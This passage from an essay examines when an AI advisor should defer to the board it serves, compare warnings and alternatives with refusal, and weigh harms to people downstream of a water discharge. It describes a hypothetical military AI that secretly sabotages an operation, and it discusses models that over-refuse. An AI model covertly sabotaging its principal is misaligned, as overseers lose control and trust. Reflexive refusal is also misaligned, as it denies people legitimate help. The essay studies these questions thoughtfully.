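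*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites European court rulings on the precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments may restrict a product before scientists can establish how dangerous it is, as long as real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises and the restrictions are objective and non-discriminatory. One case concerned trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent for which nobody could say what level of exposure was dangerous. These rulings support acting on doubtful forecasts of later harm. They give less support to the water treatment, because restricting a solvent costs companies money but doesn't injure some people to protect others.

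Much of climate policy resembles the solvent case. Lloyd notes that someone who emits greenhouse gases harms later people rather than merely failing to help them. A limit on harming third parties therefore supports cutting emissions. It would count against particular measures, such as flooding a village to build a hydroelectric dam, and a government should have to show good evidence for those measures and a lack of less harmful alternatives.

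So the date of a benefit is a poor guide to how far an advisor should trust it. The HPV programme is supported by trials and by records from people vaccinated years ago, and it protects the same people who risk a reaction. The case for the water treatment is a 20% estimate by people who want it to go ahead, and the people at risk get nothing. An advisor should ask for stronger evidence when the harm is grave, when outsiders bear it and when they have had no chance to dispute the forecast. For the water treatment, it could ask whether the method has worked anywhere else and whether scientists without a stake in it agree with the 20% estimate. Requiring such evidence would still allow vaccination but would stop many speculative projects.

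### The case for leaving the decision to the principal

Even if all of this is right about what the board may do, an advisor may still have no right to enforce it. Parfit's distinction between a community's moral error and a government's authority to override it applies just as well to an AI system. A town clerk who believes the council has made an unjust decision can object or resign, but she can't replace the decision with her own.

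The board is also accountable in ways the advisor isn't. Regulators can refuse it a discharge licence, people downstream can sue it and its customers can vote it out, but none of them can remove an AI system's moral views. If a developer chose five injuries prevented for each one caused as the right threshold, that threshold would apply to thousands of public bodies without any legislature having discussed it. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies' position to being in charge of hiring for all of humanity's future workforce. Developers also disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a market in which Claude has a reputation for conscience, Grok for obedience and GPT for pragmatism, and asks whose ethics a model should follow when it triages patients or evaluates employees.

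An advisor also sees only the information its principal gives it. The board may have spent two years negotiating with the downstream district and agreed on compensation that the request doesn't mention. In that case, an advisor that refused to help in order to protect people downstream would be rejecting an arrangement they had accepted.

Finally, the principal remains responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy keeps its democratic legitimacy only if it attributes all responsibility to human beings, including for what they do with the help of AI. Those people need real discretion as well as something to lose. An official whose advisor hid some of the options would still take the blame but would have less discretion. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*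 (2025), from the defence company Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies a similar principle to military systems. It lists proportionality among its requirements but leaves the human as the "final and sole decision-maker".

A scenario from MacAskill and Davidson makes a strong case against an advisor that secretly steers or sabotages its principal. They imagine a military AI that reasonably concludes an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon and replaces the system with one that only follows instructions. In their alternative, the AI follows clear rules that both parties helped write and the public has tested, and it assists with the operation. They don't claim that either outcome is the ethical one, but the comparison suggests that published limits are easier to defend and more likely to last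 than a model's private judgement.

The case against an advisor that openly declines is weaker. A consultant who won't design the discharge takes no power from the board, which can still go ahead without her. Her refusal becomes a veto only if every other consultant would refuse too. A model with a dominant share of the market comes closer to having that veto than any person does, so developers have a reason to keep the grounds for refusal few and public.

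Complete obedience would also shift power. In 1991, coup leaders ordered Soviet special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, and the commanders refused. MacAskill and Davidson use this as an example of an individual decision that changed history. If AI systems that always complied replaced the people who might refuse such an order, leaders would gain a freedom that nobody had voted to give them either. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* gives the milder example of a lorry driver who delays his delivery to help at a car crash, and few employers would want him to drive past.

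The principal's responsibility does not cancel everyone else's. An engineer who designs an unsafe outflow because her client told her to is partly to blame for the injuries. Nobody can punish an AI system in the same way, but people can hold its developer to account, and a developer may reasonably limit what its product helps to do. Anthropic's constitution, as reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through someone else's free choice. On that view, recommending the discharge is less serious than releasing the chemical, but this does not make it acceptable.

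### Four responses

An advisor that has doubts about the treatment can do more than comply or refuse.

| Response | What the board gets | What the advisor withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The analysis and a recommendation, with the downstream injuries shown separately | Nothing |
| Present alternatives | The same, plus options that injure fewer people | Nothing |
| Decline to recommend | The facts, forecasts and options | A verdict |
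| Refuse to help | An open refusal and the reason for it | Work on the harmful plan |

A warning places almost no burden on the board and respects its authority. The advisor could say that the treatment's apparent benefit depends on applying the board's discount rate to people who have no say in it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is an exploratory note that its author describes as very tentative. The forum version, *AI for decision advice*, says that the author sometimes wanted AI systems to raise an ethical consideration the user had missed, without applying pressure, and that leading models did this less than he would have liked. It also warns that a model can become annoying or start pushing an agenda. A board determined to proceed can still ignore a warning.

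Presenting alternatives is usually more useful. A board may welcome a suggestion to install a filter even if it would resent a lecture on its neighbours' rights. The advisor can point out that one option achieves the same result with nine fewer injuries, and it doesn't need to settle the discount rate or the five-to-one threshold to do so. Offering alternatives also gives the responsible official more discretion, which answers much of the worry about unaccountable power. However, the advisor must know enough about water treatment to find the filter, and sometimes no better option exists.

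The advisor may have to weigh harms that are hard to compare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems supporting high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't rank every outcome on a single scale. He would allow a system to conclude that neither of two outcomes is clearly better. It could then do nothing, ask for human supervision or search harder for a clearly better option, though he considers none of these ideal.

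In the water case, the advisor could decline to make a recommendation if the answer depended on which discount rate and threshold it chose from those that reasonable people defend. It should explain why, because the board might otherwise take its silence for approval. Declining would be evasive when the answer is clear. For example, if the filter is available and works equally well, the advisor should say that the board ought to use it.

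Refusal is appropriate in the gravest cases, such as when a board wants to conceal the discharge from the people it will injure, or insists on the unfiltered version to save a trivial sum. In other cases, refusal is easy to overuse. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes language models that won't help users evade even unjust or absurd rules, and Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as "automatically safe".

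Refusing can also leave the people downstream worse off. Suppose half of all boards would install the filter if an advisor suggested it, and the rest would discharge without one. There would be 5.5 early injuries on average. If the advisor refused outright, and 90% of boards switched to a more obedient model that never mentioned the filter, there would be 9. Some people will think an advisor should refuse to take part in the harm regardless, as a doctor might refuse to assist at an execution even if her absence made it more painful. But an advisor can refuse to plan the unfiltered discharge and still explain how to install the filter.
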